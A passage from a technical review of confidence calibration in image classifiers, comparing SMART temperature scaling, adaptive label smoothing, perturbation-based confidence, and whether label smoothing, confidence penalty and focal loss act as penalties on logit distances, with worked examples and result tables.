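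Guo, Tao and colleagues argue against fitting SMART with cross-entropy because cross-entropy can improve while calibration gets worse. Predictions with the same logit gap share one temperature, although some may be overconfident and others underconfident because their remaining logits differ. No single temperature suits both, and the two losses can be lowest at different temperatures. When they fitted SMART with cross-entropy on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, cross-entropy fell throughout 80 epochs, but ECE began to rise after epoch 30, though only by 8 per cent in relative terms.

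They also prove that a related objective, computed for each prediction rather than for bin averages, bounds a bin-free version of calibration error. The bound includes a constant term for smoothing, which can be as large as 0.19 with their settings. The methods they compare differ by at most a few percentage points on clean ImageNet, so the bound is too loose to explain which one does best.

The choice of loss matters a great deal in the experiments, especially for transformers. The table gives the ECE on ImageNet after fitting each kind of temperature with each loss.

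| Network | Temperature | Fitted with cross-entropy | Fitted with smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | One for all pictures | 2.04% | 2.12% |
| ResNet-50 | From the logit gap (SMART) | 0.93% | 0.52% |
| ViT-B/16 | One for all pictures | 3.73% | 3.08% |
| ViT-B/16 | From the logit gap (SMART) | 3.62% | 0.48% |

For ViT-B/16, using the gap made almost no difference when the loss was cross-entropy, and changing the loss made only a modest difference with a single temperature. Making both changes removed most of the calibration error. One likely reason is that cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct class even when the network predicted another one, whereas ECE uses only the top class. Lowering the temperature to correct underconfident predictions can therefore greatly increase cross-entropy on misclassified examples.

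A method fitted on nearly the same quantity used to evaluate it has an advantage over methods fitted on something else, so it helps to check cross-entropy as well. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, SMART lowered cross-entropy on test images from 1.54 to 1.05, so the probabilities improved by that measure too. But for a Wide ResNet trained with a focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, cross-entropy rose slightly, from 0.747 to 0.758, while the ECE fell from 2.1 to 1.1 per cent.

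### SMART's results

Guo, Tao and colleagues tested SMART on 26 combinations of network and dataset. They compared it with methods including parameterized temperature scaling, in which a larger network chooses the temperature from the logits, and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve from scores to accuracy. The table shows some of the ECEs in per cent. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings of the ImageNet classes, and the ImageNet-C figures are for the strongest level of corruption.

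| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | One temperature | Parameterized temperature | Spline | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.24 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.74 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 15.34 | 4.50 | 1.96 | 3.76 | 1.80 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.65 | 2.17 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.62 | 3.60 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 13.82 | 1.97 | 1.12 | 5.61 | 0.62 |
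| ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | 8.28 | 5.24 | 1.27 | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, ResNet-50 | 22.32 | 2.06 | 1.69 | 9.76 | 0.92 |

SMART had the lowest ECE in 24 of the 26 combinations, tied with the spline method in one and lost narrowly to it in another. With bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, another method beat it in six combinations, by at most 0.36 points. (Guo, Tao and colleagues count 24 wins by this measure as well, which doesn't match the figures they list.)

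Many of the differences between the best methods are too small to matter. On ImageNet, Guo, Tao and colleagues used 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images for fitting and the other 40,000 for testing. With 40,000 test images, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly 0.5 per cent by chance if half its predictions fell in the top bin and the rest were spread evenly across the other fourteen. SMART's ECE is already at about that level for most ImageNet networks, so there is little further improvement to measure with ECE, and a competitor at 0.6 per cent may be just as good.

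The same caution applies to the experiment in which Guo, Tao and colleagues compared the gap with other inputs by training the temperature network on each of six signals in turn. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the ECE was 0.52 per cent with the gap, 0.87 per cent with the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and 0.97 per cent with the confidence. The gap gave the lowest ECE for all five networks, though the difference was small for DenseNet-121 (0.57 against 0.62 per cent). Using a single temperature for every picture gave an ECE of 2.17 per cent on the ResNet-50, so most of the improvement there came from letting the temperature vary between pictures, and a smaller part from basing it on the gap.

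A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that SMART has calibrated each gap group. SMART's objective uses confidence bins, in which overconfidence at small gaps can offset underconfidence at large ones. Comparing confidence with accuracy within each gap group would test this directly.

Guo, Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap excludes every class below the runner-up, which is a disadvantage when a network gives many classes similar scores. They consider this a reasonable trade-off for a method that doesn't overfit small calibration sets.

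### Cost, data and changed conditions

Both methods need labelled pictures that the network has not trained on. AR-AdaLS also requires retraining the network and running attacks on the whole training set and the validation set, whereas SMART needs only the network's logits for the held-out pictures. On ImageNet, SMART took 23 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for temperature scaling and about 1,050 for parameterized temperature scaling. Qin and colleagues used 25,000 held-out pictures for ImageNet, and Guo, Tao and colleagues used 10,000. Guo, Tao and colleagues describe SMART as effective with as few as 50, although they also found that every method struggled with very small samples.

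SMART can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence because its temperature can be above or below 1. It does not change robust margins. AR-AdaLS changes the network's weights and therefore its decision boundary, so the precomputed ranking it uses may become outdated.

Nobody has compared AR-AdaLS and SMART on the same trained network. Both groups report results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, where AR-AdaLS reduced the ECE from 6.1 to 2.3 per cent and SMART reduced it from 15.3 to 1.8 per cent. Temperature scaling reduced it to 4.3 per cent in one case and 4.5 per cent in the other. On these figures, SMART does at least as well with far less work, but the different starting points show that the networks were trained differently. The methods could also be combined. Guo, Tao and colleagues applied SMART to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with uniform label smoothing, and the ECE fell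 from 7.8 to 1.5 per cent.

Guo, Tao and colleagues' results on changed data look much better than those for AR-AdaLS, but the tests were probably not equally hard. Qin and colleagues trained and tuned on clean pictures and tested on corrupted ones. Guo, Tao and colleagues state that for ImageNet-related datasets they fitted on 20 per cent of the validation set, which suggests that they calibrated on corrupted pictures for ImageNet-C and on sketches for ImageNet-Sketch. The results for temperature scaling support this reading. A single temperature lowered the ECE on sketches from 22.3 to 2.1 per cent. The same network's ECE on ordinary photographs was only 3.7 per cent, so a temperature fitted on those is unlikely to have been high enough to correct the sketches this well. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, where the temperature was fitted on clean data, the ECE on CIFAR-100-C fell only from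 18.2 to 14.0 per cent.

If that is right, SMART's figures show how well it recalibrates a network once labelled examples of the new conditions are available, but not how it would behave under an unanticipated change. Unanticipated change is the harder problem, and the one AR-AdaLS addresses. The results on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, add little here because the uncorrected ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy and ECE on it as on ordinary ImageNet.

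### Smoothing by other signs of difficulty

The idea of smoothing labels more near the decision boundary predates AR-AdaLS. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) traces it to work from 2017 that based the amount of smoothing on the error rate of an ideal classifier, which is highest where classes overlap. The paper shows that variational learning, which trains a distribution over weights instead of a single set, automatically produces label noise that varies from example to example, so a designer might not need a separate rule for the amount of smoothing.

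*FedLAS* (2026) sets the smoothing for each example from the size of its feature vector in the network, without running any attacks. It detects both underconfidence and overconfidence and adjusts the smoothing in either direction, which addresses the weakness of a target that can never rise above 1. Other methods let the smoothing depend on the logits.

Difficulty-dependent smoothing can improve robustness as well as calibration. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) addresses adversarial training, where a network trains on attacked images and hard examples can reduce the robustness it gains. Neither removing the hard examples nor smoothing only those above a set difficulty solved the problem, because the right cut-off depended on the dataset and the strength of the attack. The paper instead makes smoothing proportional to difficulty. AR-AdaLS arrives at a similar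 method by measuring overconfidence in each group.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses perturbations to correct underconfidence. The inverse attack lowers the network's confidence as far as possible while keeping its answer correct. In one example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a Samoyed with 40.1 per cent confidence. An ordinary attack changed the answer to "Eskimo", another dog breed, with 76 per cent confidence, while an inverse attack of the same size kept the answer as Samoyed but reduced the confidence to 2.3 per cent. Training on pictures altered by the inverse attack, with their correct labels, should raise confidence where it is needlessly fragile. The example also shows that confidence can change greatly without the picture crossing a decision boundary.

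### Confidence from stability under perturbation

Some methods use stability itself as the confidence instead of applying a correction. *Consistency Calibration* (2024) classifies 100 slightly changed copies of each test picture. The new confidence is the share of copies that get the same answer. On CIFAR-10, making the copies with random cropping and mirroring, which were already used in training, reduced the calibration error considerably. Adding colour changes and blur made both calibration and accuracy worse.

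A simple case shows why the strength of the perturbation matters so much. Suppose a classifier has a single straight decision boundary, and the copies differ from the input by random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A copy keeps the original answer unless the noise pushes it across the boundary, so the expected share of copies that agree is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

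where $r$ is the robust margin and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Agreement is then a direct conversion of robust margin into confidence, with $\sigma$ playing a part similar to temperature.

The steep linear network from the earlier test cases classified inputs with margins of 0.01 and 0.03 correctly 73.1 and 95.3 per cent of the time. With $\sigma = 0.0162$, agreement is 73.1 and 96.8 per cent, which is close to perfect calibration. For the two noisy clusters, with margins between 4 and 6, the same noise gives 100 per cent agreement, although only 80 per cent of the answers are right. Agreement for a point in the middle of a cluster would fall to 80 per cent only if $\sigma$ were 5.9, which is not a small perturbation. So the noise level, like a temperature, needs tuning on labelled data, and one level won't suit both kinds of data.

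Lane lists consistency as an alternative view of calibration, in which a classifier is consistent if its confidence equals its rate of agreement under small perturbations. This definition doesn't involve the true labels, so a classifier could be perfectly consistent on the noisy clusters, with confidence and agreement both at 100 per cent, and still be wrong a fifth of the time.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether stability adds information that the original logits lack. They applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score combined how often the prediction stayed the same with how little the confidence changed. They measured how well this score separated correct from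 incorrect predictions.

| Score | AUROC for detecting errors |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.876 |
| Logit gap | 0.874 |
| Consistency score | 0.819 |
| Share of unchanged answers alone | 0.700 |

These averages are for convolutional networks on four datasets. Confidence also beat the consistency score on average for vision transformers and for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Confidence needs only one pass through the network, while consistency took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

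Kalita and Singh explain the result with the inequality behind the certified radius. A perturbation can change the answer only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between them. Whether the answer changes therefore depends on the gap, which is already known, and on the size of the movement. Stability can add information only if the logits move differently for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same starting logits. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar gaps, the size of the movement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of just 0.515.

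The exceptions were inputs on which confidence was misleading. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, consistency detected errors better than the gap, but not on kinds of corruption that were absent when the method was fitted. When attacks changed no pixel by more than 2/255, consistency separated attacked from clean pictures with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, worse than chance, because attacked pictures tended to get higher confidence than clean ones. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but then changes the classifier's answer much less often.

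Mild, fixed changes to an input are a poor substitute for the robust margin, which depends on the most damaging direction. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the margin itself, measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as a score for detecting errors. In a ResNet-18, the median margin was 0.00089 for correct predictions and 0.00017 for wrong ones. A rough estimate of the margin is enough, since only the ranking matters. The paper's fastest method picks one direction from the gradient, measures how quickly the gap between the top logit and each other class's logit shrinks along that direction, and extrapolates linearly to the first crossing. It detected errors about as well as standard attacks and was 46.5 times faster.

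Adversarial training raised the median margin to 0.0033 for correct predictions and 0.0005 for wrong ones, but it did not make errors easier to detect. The AUROC stayed at about 0.825 because both kinds of prediction had moved away from the boundary. Yan and Weng therefore changed the training so that it pushes only correctly classified pictures away from the boundary. For misclassified pictures, it uses the perturbation that lowers the loss most, which lets them stay close to the correct region. Combined with the margin score, this training reduced one measure of detection error by up to 29.3 per cent compared with earlier methods. However, a network that fits its training set almost perfectly leaves few misclassified pictures for the second part of the training to use. Even when margins rank predictions well, turning them into calibrated probabilities still requires measuring how often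 predictions with a given margin are right.

Two further methods learn from examples how to use stability, instead of assuming a fixed relation. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, look for predictions that are wrong despite a confidence of at least 90 per cent in seven two-class tabular datasets. They move each input 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the way towards a nearby training example and record how much the prediction changes. They combine this with the confidence, the distance from the training data and the labels of the neighbours. A simple stability score found the confident errors best on some datasets and a learned combination did on others, so no single signal was reliable on all of them. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The method shifts the model's last internal representation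 step by step in the direction that makes the chosen word less likely, and records how the output changes. A small classifier, trained on answers known to be right or wrong, then estimates from these records the probability that the answer is correct.

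## Can calibration losses be written as penalties on logit distances?

Some training losses improve calibration without measuring any margin. The best known are label smoothing, the confidence penalty and the focal loss, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that they remain the most popular choices for image classification. Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, argued that all three approximate a linear penalty that pushes every logit distance towards zero. Murugesan, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated the claim for medical images in *Calibrating Segmentation Networks with Margin-based Label Smoothing*, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) restated the label smoothing part for language models.

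Label smoothing can be written as a penalty on logit distances, and the equivalence is exact when the prediction is correct. The confidence penalty can be written this way only in part, and the focal loss cannot.

### The linear penalty

If all the logit distances $d_k$ are zero, every class gets the same probability, $1/K$, and the network's output is useless. Liu and colleagues therefore treat zero distances as a constraint that training enforces only softly. A soft penalty is a term added to the loss that is lowest when the constraint holds and higher when it doesn't. The simplest one is proportional to the mean logit distance:

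$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k d_k$$

For the cat picture, with distances of 0, 2 and 3, $D$ is 1.67. A linear penalty has the same gradient at a distance of 20 as at a distance of 2.

To resemble the linear penalty, a loss has to keep growing roughly in proportion to the logit distances, as well as meet the definition of a soft penalty. The definition alone isn't enough, because many functions are lowest when all logits are equal.

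### Label smoothing

The loss with smoothed targets is a weighted sum of two parts. The ordinary cross-entropy has weight $1-\varepsilon$, and the average of $-\ln \hat p_k$ over all classes has weight $\varepsilon$. Apart from a constant, that average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution $u$, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal:

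$$D_{KL}(u\,\|\,\hat p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln\frac{1/K}{\hat p_k}$$

In terms of logit distances, the softmax formula gives $-\ln \hat p_k = d_k + \ln\sum_j e^{-d_j}$. Substituting this into the divergence yields

$$D_{KL}(u\,\|\,\hat p) = D + \ln\sum_j e^{-d_j} - \ln K$$

The top class has distance zero, so its term is 1 and the sum is at least 1. None of the $K$ terms exceeds 1, so the sum is at most $K$. The divergence therefore lies between $D - \ln K$ and $D$, as Liu and colleagues prove.

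With logits of 4, 1, 0 and −1, the distances are 0, 3, 4 and 5, and their mean, $D$, is 3. The exponentials of the negative distances sum to 1.075, so the divergence is 3 + 0.07 − 1.39, or about 1.69. As the nonzero distances grow, the sum approaches 1 and the divergence approaches $D$ minus a constant. The constant has no effect on training.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, give an exact version. If the cross-entropy keeps its full weight, the logarithms cancel and the smoothed loss becomes

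$$\text{cross-entropy} + \varepsilon\,(z_y - \bar z)$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $\bar z$ is the mean logit. When the prediction is correct, $z_y$ is the largest logit and the bracket equals $D$. For such examples, label smoothing is exactly cross-entropy plus $\varepsilon$ times the mean logit distance.

Cross-entropy keeps the penalty from driving the distances to zero. Suppose the wrong classes all have the same logit, which is $g$ below the correct one. Cross-entropy pushes this gap up with force $1-\hat p$, which weakens as confidence grows, while the penalty pushes it down with a constant force of $\varepsilon(K-1)/K$. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two balance when $1-\hat p$ is 0.045. The confidence is 0.955, each wrong class has a probability of 0.005, and the gap is ln(0.955/0.005), or about 5.25.

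Liu and colleagues accept that training does not reach the trivial solution, but they argue that constantly pushing the logits towards it may still prevent the best compromise between accuracy and calibration. They therefore propose a penalty that applies only to logit distances above a threshold.

Giving every example a finite target logit also affects where the decision boundary ends up. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analysed two-class linear classifiers with a convex penalty on the logits, a family that includes label smoothing. Soudry and colleagues showed that without a penalty, training moves towards the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples. With a penalty, each example's loss is lowest at some finite logit. A linear classifier usually can't give every example that logit, so training moves towards weights that cluster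 the logits tightly around it. For normally distributed data, Beck and colleagues prove that these weights point in the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule based on the mean and covariance of the data.

In their simulations with a squared penalty, even a weak penalty changed this direction abruptly. Strengthening the penalty changed the length of the weights considerably but their direction only a little. Since accuracy depends on the direction alone, the strength of the penalty mostly affects confidence. Label smoothing can also change robust margins, because it moves the boundary.

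### Predictions that the network gets wrong

When a prediction is wrong, the correct class lies a distance $d_y$ below the top class, and Zhou and colleagues' bracketed term equals $D - d_y$. The smoothed loss therefore contains the linear penalty minus a term that grows with $d_y$.

For the fox picture that the network classified as a cat, the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0.5 for fox. The mean logit distance is 0.67 and the fox logit is 1.5 below the top, so the bracket is 0.67 − 1.5 = −0.83. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers the loss on this picture by 0.083, while a linear penalty of the same weight raises it by 0.067. The gradients, listed in the table, also differ. A positive gradient means that a training step lowers the logit.

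| Loss | Cat (predicted) | Dog | Fox (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.547 | +0.331 | −0.878 |
| With label smoothing | +0.513 | +0.298 | −0.811 |
| With the linear penalty | +0.613 | +0.298 | −0.911 |

Label smoothing corrects this mistake more slowly than cross-entropy does, and the linear penalty corrects it faster. Zhou and colleagues call the slower correction "error amplification", which is a bit strong, since the total gradient still raises the fox logit and lowers the cat logit.

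Their remedy, MaxSup, replaces the correct class's logit in the bracket with the largest logit. This makes it exactly the linear penalty, $\varepsilon D$, for right and wrong predictions alike. On ImageNet, it gave a small vision transformer an accuracy of 76.5 per cent, compared with 76.1 for label smoothing and 74.4 for ordinary training. The evidence on calibration is thinner. For a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the ECE was 14.5 per cent with MaxSup, 15.8 with label smoothing and 26.0 with cross-entropy, but label smoothing had the lowest cross-entropy on the test pictures. (The text beside that table gives ECEs of 14.8 and 17.4 for the two methods.)

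Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trace to the same asymmetry why label smoothing makes it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. If the top class is correct with probability $a$, label smoothing adds an average downward push of $\varepsilon(a - 1/K)$ on the top logit compared with cross-entropy. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this push is 0.0425 when $a = 0.95$ but only 0.02 when $a = 0.5$, whereas the linear penalty would push by 0.045 in both cases. Label smoothing therefore holds back the top logit most where the network is most reliable.

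In Xia and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with label smoothing were worse at using confidence to separate correct predictions from wrong ones, both in image classification and in labelling street scenes, and more smoothing made them worse still. When errors were limited to 1 per cent of accepted ImageNet predictions, the smoothed networks could accept almost none. Smoothing can still improve calibration, because the ECE can fall when all confidences fall, whatever happens to their order. But these results suggest that uniform smoothing poorly targets overconfidence near the decision boundary, where predictions are more often wrong.

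### The confidence penalty

The confidence penalty subtracts $\beta$ times the entropy of the prediction from the cross-entropy, so it favours spread-out predictions. Apart from a constant, the negative entropy is also a divergence from uniform, but with the two distributions in the opposite order, $D_{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,u)$. It is lowest when all logits are equal, so it is a soft penalty that pushes logit distances toward zero.

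The order of the distributions matters a great deal when logit distances are large. The divergence in label smoothing weights every class equally, so a class with almost no probability contributes a large term, whereas entropy weights each class by its own probability, so the same class contributes almost nothing. Multiplying the earlier example's logits by 2 and by 4 shows the difference.

| Logits | Mean logit distance | Divergence in label smoothing | Divergence in the confidence penalty |
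|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0, −1 | 3 | 1.69 | 1.08 |
| 8, 2, 0, −2 | 6 | 4.62 | 1.37 |
| 16, 4, 0, −4 | 12 | 10.61 | 1.39 |

The last column can never exceed $\ln K$, which is 1.386 for four classes. One half of the earlier result does carry over. Adding the two divergences gives

$$D_{KL}(u\,\|\,\hat p) + D_{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,u) = D - \sum_k \hat p_k d_k$$

so neither divergence exceeds $D$. But no lower limit that rises with $D$ can hold for a quantity that stops at $\ln K$. Liu and colleagues note that the divergence is reversed and still apply their result to it, although the proof covers only the order used in label smoothing.

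The gradient of the confidence penalty also vanishes as confidence approaches 1. If every wrong class's logit is $g$ below the correct one, the penalty reduces the gap with a gradient of size $\beta g\hat p(1-\hat p)$. Cross-entropy increases it with a gradient of size $1-\hat p$, which vanishes too, so the two balance at a finite gap, where $g\hat p = 1/\beta$. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight that Liu and colleagues used, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 0.9996. A weight of 0.3 would reduce the gap to 3.9 and the confidence to 0.85.

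This may explain why the confidence penalty had so little effect in several of their experiments. The table gives the ECEs in per cent. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, Tiny-ImageNet contains small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, and 20 Newsgroups is a set of texts.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Confidence penalty | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
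| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 3.01 | 2.79 | 3.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.17 | 2.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 4.97 | 4.68 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| CUB-200-2011, ResNet-101 | 6.75 | 5.55 | 5.16 | 8.41 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 22.75 | 22.97 | 8.07 | 10.80 |

On the newsgroup texts, label smoothing removed most of the calibration error and the confidence penalty removed none. The confidence penalty might have done better with a larger $\beta$, so the table doesn't show that it is a poor method, but at these settings it is not interchangeable with label smoothing.

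### Focal loss

The focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the correct class's probability $\hat p_y$ grows:

$$-(1-\hat p_y)^\gamma \ln \hat p_y$$

With $\gamma = 3$ and $\hat p_y = 0.9$, the factor is 0.001, so training concentrates on examples that the network finds hard. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found that it can greatly improve calibration. They also proved, for $\gamma \ge 1$, that

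$$\text{focal loss} \;\ge\; \text{cross-entropy} - \gamma H(\hat p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The right-hand side is cross-entropy with a confidence penalty of weight $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues rely on this inequality to include the focal loss in their claim.

A lower bound like this reveals little about the effect of minimising the focal loss, because the loss can rise while the bound falls. With ten classes and $\gamma = 3$, if the correct class has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, the bound is −1.53 and the focal loss is 0.0001. If all classes are equally likely, the bound drops to −4.61 but the focal loss rises to 1.68. Both bounds are also uninformative because the focal loss is never negative.

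Subtracting the cross-entropy from the focal loss gives the exact term that the focal loss adds:

$$\bigl(1-(1-\hat p_y)^\gamma\bigr)\ln \hat p_y$$

If the claim were right, this remainder would be lowest at equal logits. For $\gamma = 1$, the remainder is $\hat p_y \ln \hat p_y$, which is lowest at $\hat p_y = 1/e$, about 0.37, whatever the number of classes. For $\gamma = 3$, it reaches its minimum of −0.80 at about $\hat p_y = 0.25$. With ten classes, equal logits give $\hat p_y = 0.1$, where the $\gamma = 3$ remainder is higher, at −0.62.

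The remainder also depends only on the correct class's probability. If that probability is 0.25, the remainder is the same whether the other 0.75 is spread over nine classes or belongs to a single wrong one. The logit distances are very different in these two cases, and the second is a fairly confident mistake, so the remainder can't be a penalty on logit distances.

The focal loss also has no finite target. Like cross-entropy, it keeps falling as the true-class margin grows. In the next table, there are ten classes, the nine wrong ones have equal logits, and the gap equals the true-class margin.

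| Gap | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Confidence penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | Focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.3026 | 2.3026 | 2.0723 | 1.6786 |
| 2.5 | 0.575 | 0.5532 | 0.6657 | 0.3916 | 0.0424 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.0589 | 0.2839 | 0.0244 | 0.00001 |
| 7.5 | 0.995 | 0.0050 | 0.3425 | 0.0008 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.4504 | −0.00004 | below 10⁻¹³ |

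Only label smoothing has a pronounced minimum. The confidence penalty has one near a logit gap of 10, but it is so shallow that reaching it would barely lower the loss. Mukhoti and colleagues note that, with one-hot labels, minimising the focal loss leads to full confidence in the correct class.

What the focal loss does change is the speed at which confidence grows. Mukhoti and colleagues show that its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

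$$(1-p)^\gamma - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p$$

with $p = \hat p_y$. For $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 1.13 at a probability of 0.2, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Training therefore pushes hard examples slightly more than cross-entropy would and nearly stops pushing easy ones.

The measured weights fit this account. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy weights became the larger ones between epochs 150 and 250, as that network was becoming miscalibrated. The researchers also trained a two-weight linear classifier on data with a tenth of the labels flipped. Both losses gave the same decision regions, but the weights grew much larger with cross-entropy, and the cross-entropy classifier made nearly all of its mistakes with over 90 per cent confidence. In this case the loss changed the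 confidences without changing the robust margins, much as temperature scaling would.

The focal loss can also overcorrect and make a network underconfident. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) notes that it is not strictly proper, so its expected value need not be lowest at the true probabilities. If an input belongs to one of two classes with probability 0.8, cross-entropy is lowest at a confidence of 0.8, but the focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest at about 0.59. A network that fits such data well would be strongly underconfident. This may have happened on a set of film reviews, where Mukhoti and colleagues report that the focal loss raised the ECE from 7.4 to 16.1 per cent and that the best temperature afterwards was 0.5. On CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy was badly overconfident, the focal loss lowered the ECE from 17.5 to 5.1 per cent.

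*Geometric Insights into Focal Loss* (2024) explains these gains differently, by proving that focal loss reduces the curvature of the likelihood under certain conditions. Neither explanation relies on a penalty on logit distances.

### The test with matched weights

Liu and colleagues tested part of their claim directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet with either label smoothing or the linear penalty, using the same weight for both in each comparison. The formula in the paper sums the penalty over classes, but their published code averages it. The average is the right choice here because it makes the penalty's weight directly comparable with $\varepsilon$. A sum over Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes would have been 200 times as strong.

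| Weight | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, linear penalty | Accuracy, label smoothing | Accuracy, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73% | 3.73% | 65.02% | 65.02% |
| 0.05 | 3.17% | 2.50% | 65.78% | 65.15% |
| 0.1 | 6.53% | 7.70% | 65.02% | 65.43% |
| 0.2 | 12.05% | 14.48% | 65.39% | 65.14% |
| 0.3 | 18.04% | 21.93% | 65.60% | 66.02% |

The *Appendix for The Devil is in the Margin* cites the similar ECE curves as support for its theory. Alone, this similarity is weak support, because increasing the weight of any penalty that lowers confidence first corrects an overconfident network and then makes it underconfident, so its ECE falls and then rises. The exact formula for label smoothing is better evidence and also explains where the curves separate. The two losses are identical on correct predictions, so apart from chance the differences must come from training images the network misclassified.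 On those images, only the linear penalty lowers the top logit, so it should reduce confidence more than label smoothing does. If the networks at high weights were underconfident, as seems likely, that would produce the higher ECEs in the last three rows.

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point across the sweep, while the ECE ranged from 2.5 to 21.9 per cent. This roughly matches what Beck and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers would predict. The sweep did not include the confidence penalty or the focal loss, for which the claim is most in doubt.

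### Losses as adjusted labels

Park, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *ACLS*, proposed a different way to unify these losses. The cross-entropy gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the label. They write the gradients of several calibration losses in the same form, with an adjusted label $q'_j$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = \hat p_j - q'_j$$

They conclude that all of these losses are variants of label smoothing that differ only in how much they adjust the label and under what conditions.

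Any differentiable loss can be written in this form by defining the adjusted label $q'_j$ as the probability minus the gradient. The form is useful for comparing losses, but sharing it doesn't show that they are related. The important difference is how the adjusted label changes during training. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, label smoothing fixes it at 0.955 for the correct class, so the gradient on that class's logit is zero once the predicted probability reaches 0.955.

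Park and colleagues also list a constant adjustment for a version of focal loss with a varying $\gamma$. Their supplement to *ACLS* shows that they treated $\gamma$ as fixed, because it was 3 for 95 per cent of the samples on Tiny-ImageNet, and then relied on Liu and colleagues' approximation instead of computing the adjustment from the gradient.

The gradient factor from Mukhoti and colleagues gives a different answer. For $\gamma = 3$, the adjusted label of the correct class is 1.26 when its probability is 0.1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 0.9004 when it is 0.9. The label is always above the current probability, so the network never reaches it. But the gap shrinks rapidly as confidence grows, so at high confidence the probability hardly changes.

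### Objectives that use correctness

A penalty on logit distances depends only on one example's logits. Suppose a network makes ten predictions with the same logits and a confidence of 0.8. The penalty is the same whether eight of them are right, which is perfect calibration, or only four, which is overconfidence by 40 percentage points. No function of the distances alone can determine whether confidence needs to fall, because that depends on how often a group of predictions is right.

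Label smoothing on Tiny-ImageNet shows how this can go wrong. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and got an ECE of 15.3 per cent and a best temperature of 1.4, so the network was overconfident. With a smoothing of 0.05, the ECE was 15.2 per cent and the best temperature was 0.7, so the network was about as underconfident as it had been overconfident without smoothing. Liu and colleagues got an ECE of 3.2 per cent with the same dataset, the same type of network and a similar amount of smoothing.

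Some training objectives do compare confidence with correctness. The maximum mean calibration error, or MMCE, is built from pairs of predictions in a training batch. Its square is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(a_i-\hat p_i)(a_j-\hat p_j)\,k(\hat p_i,\hat p_j)$$

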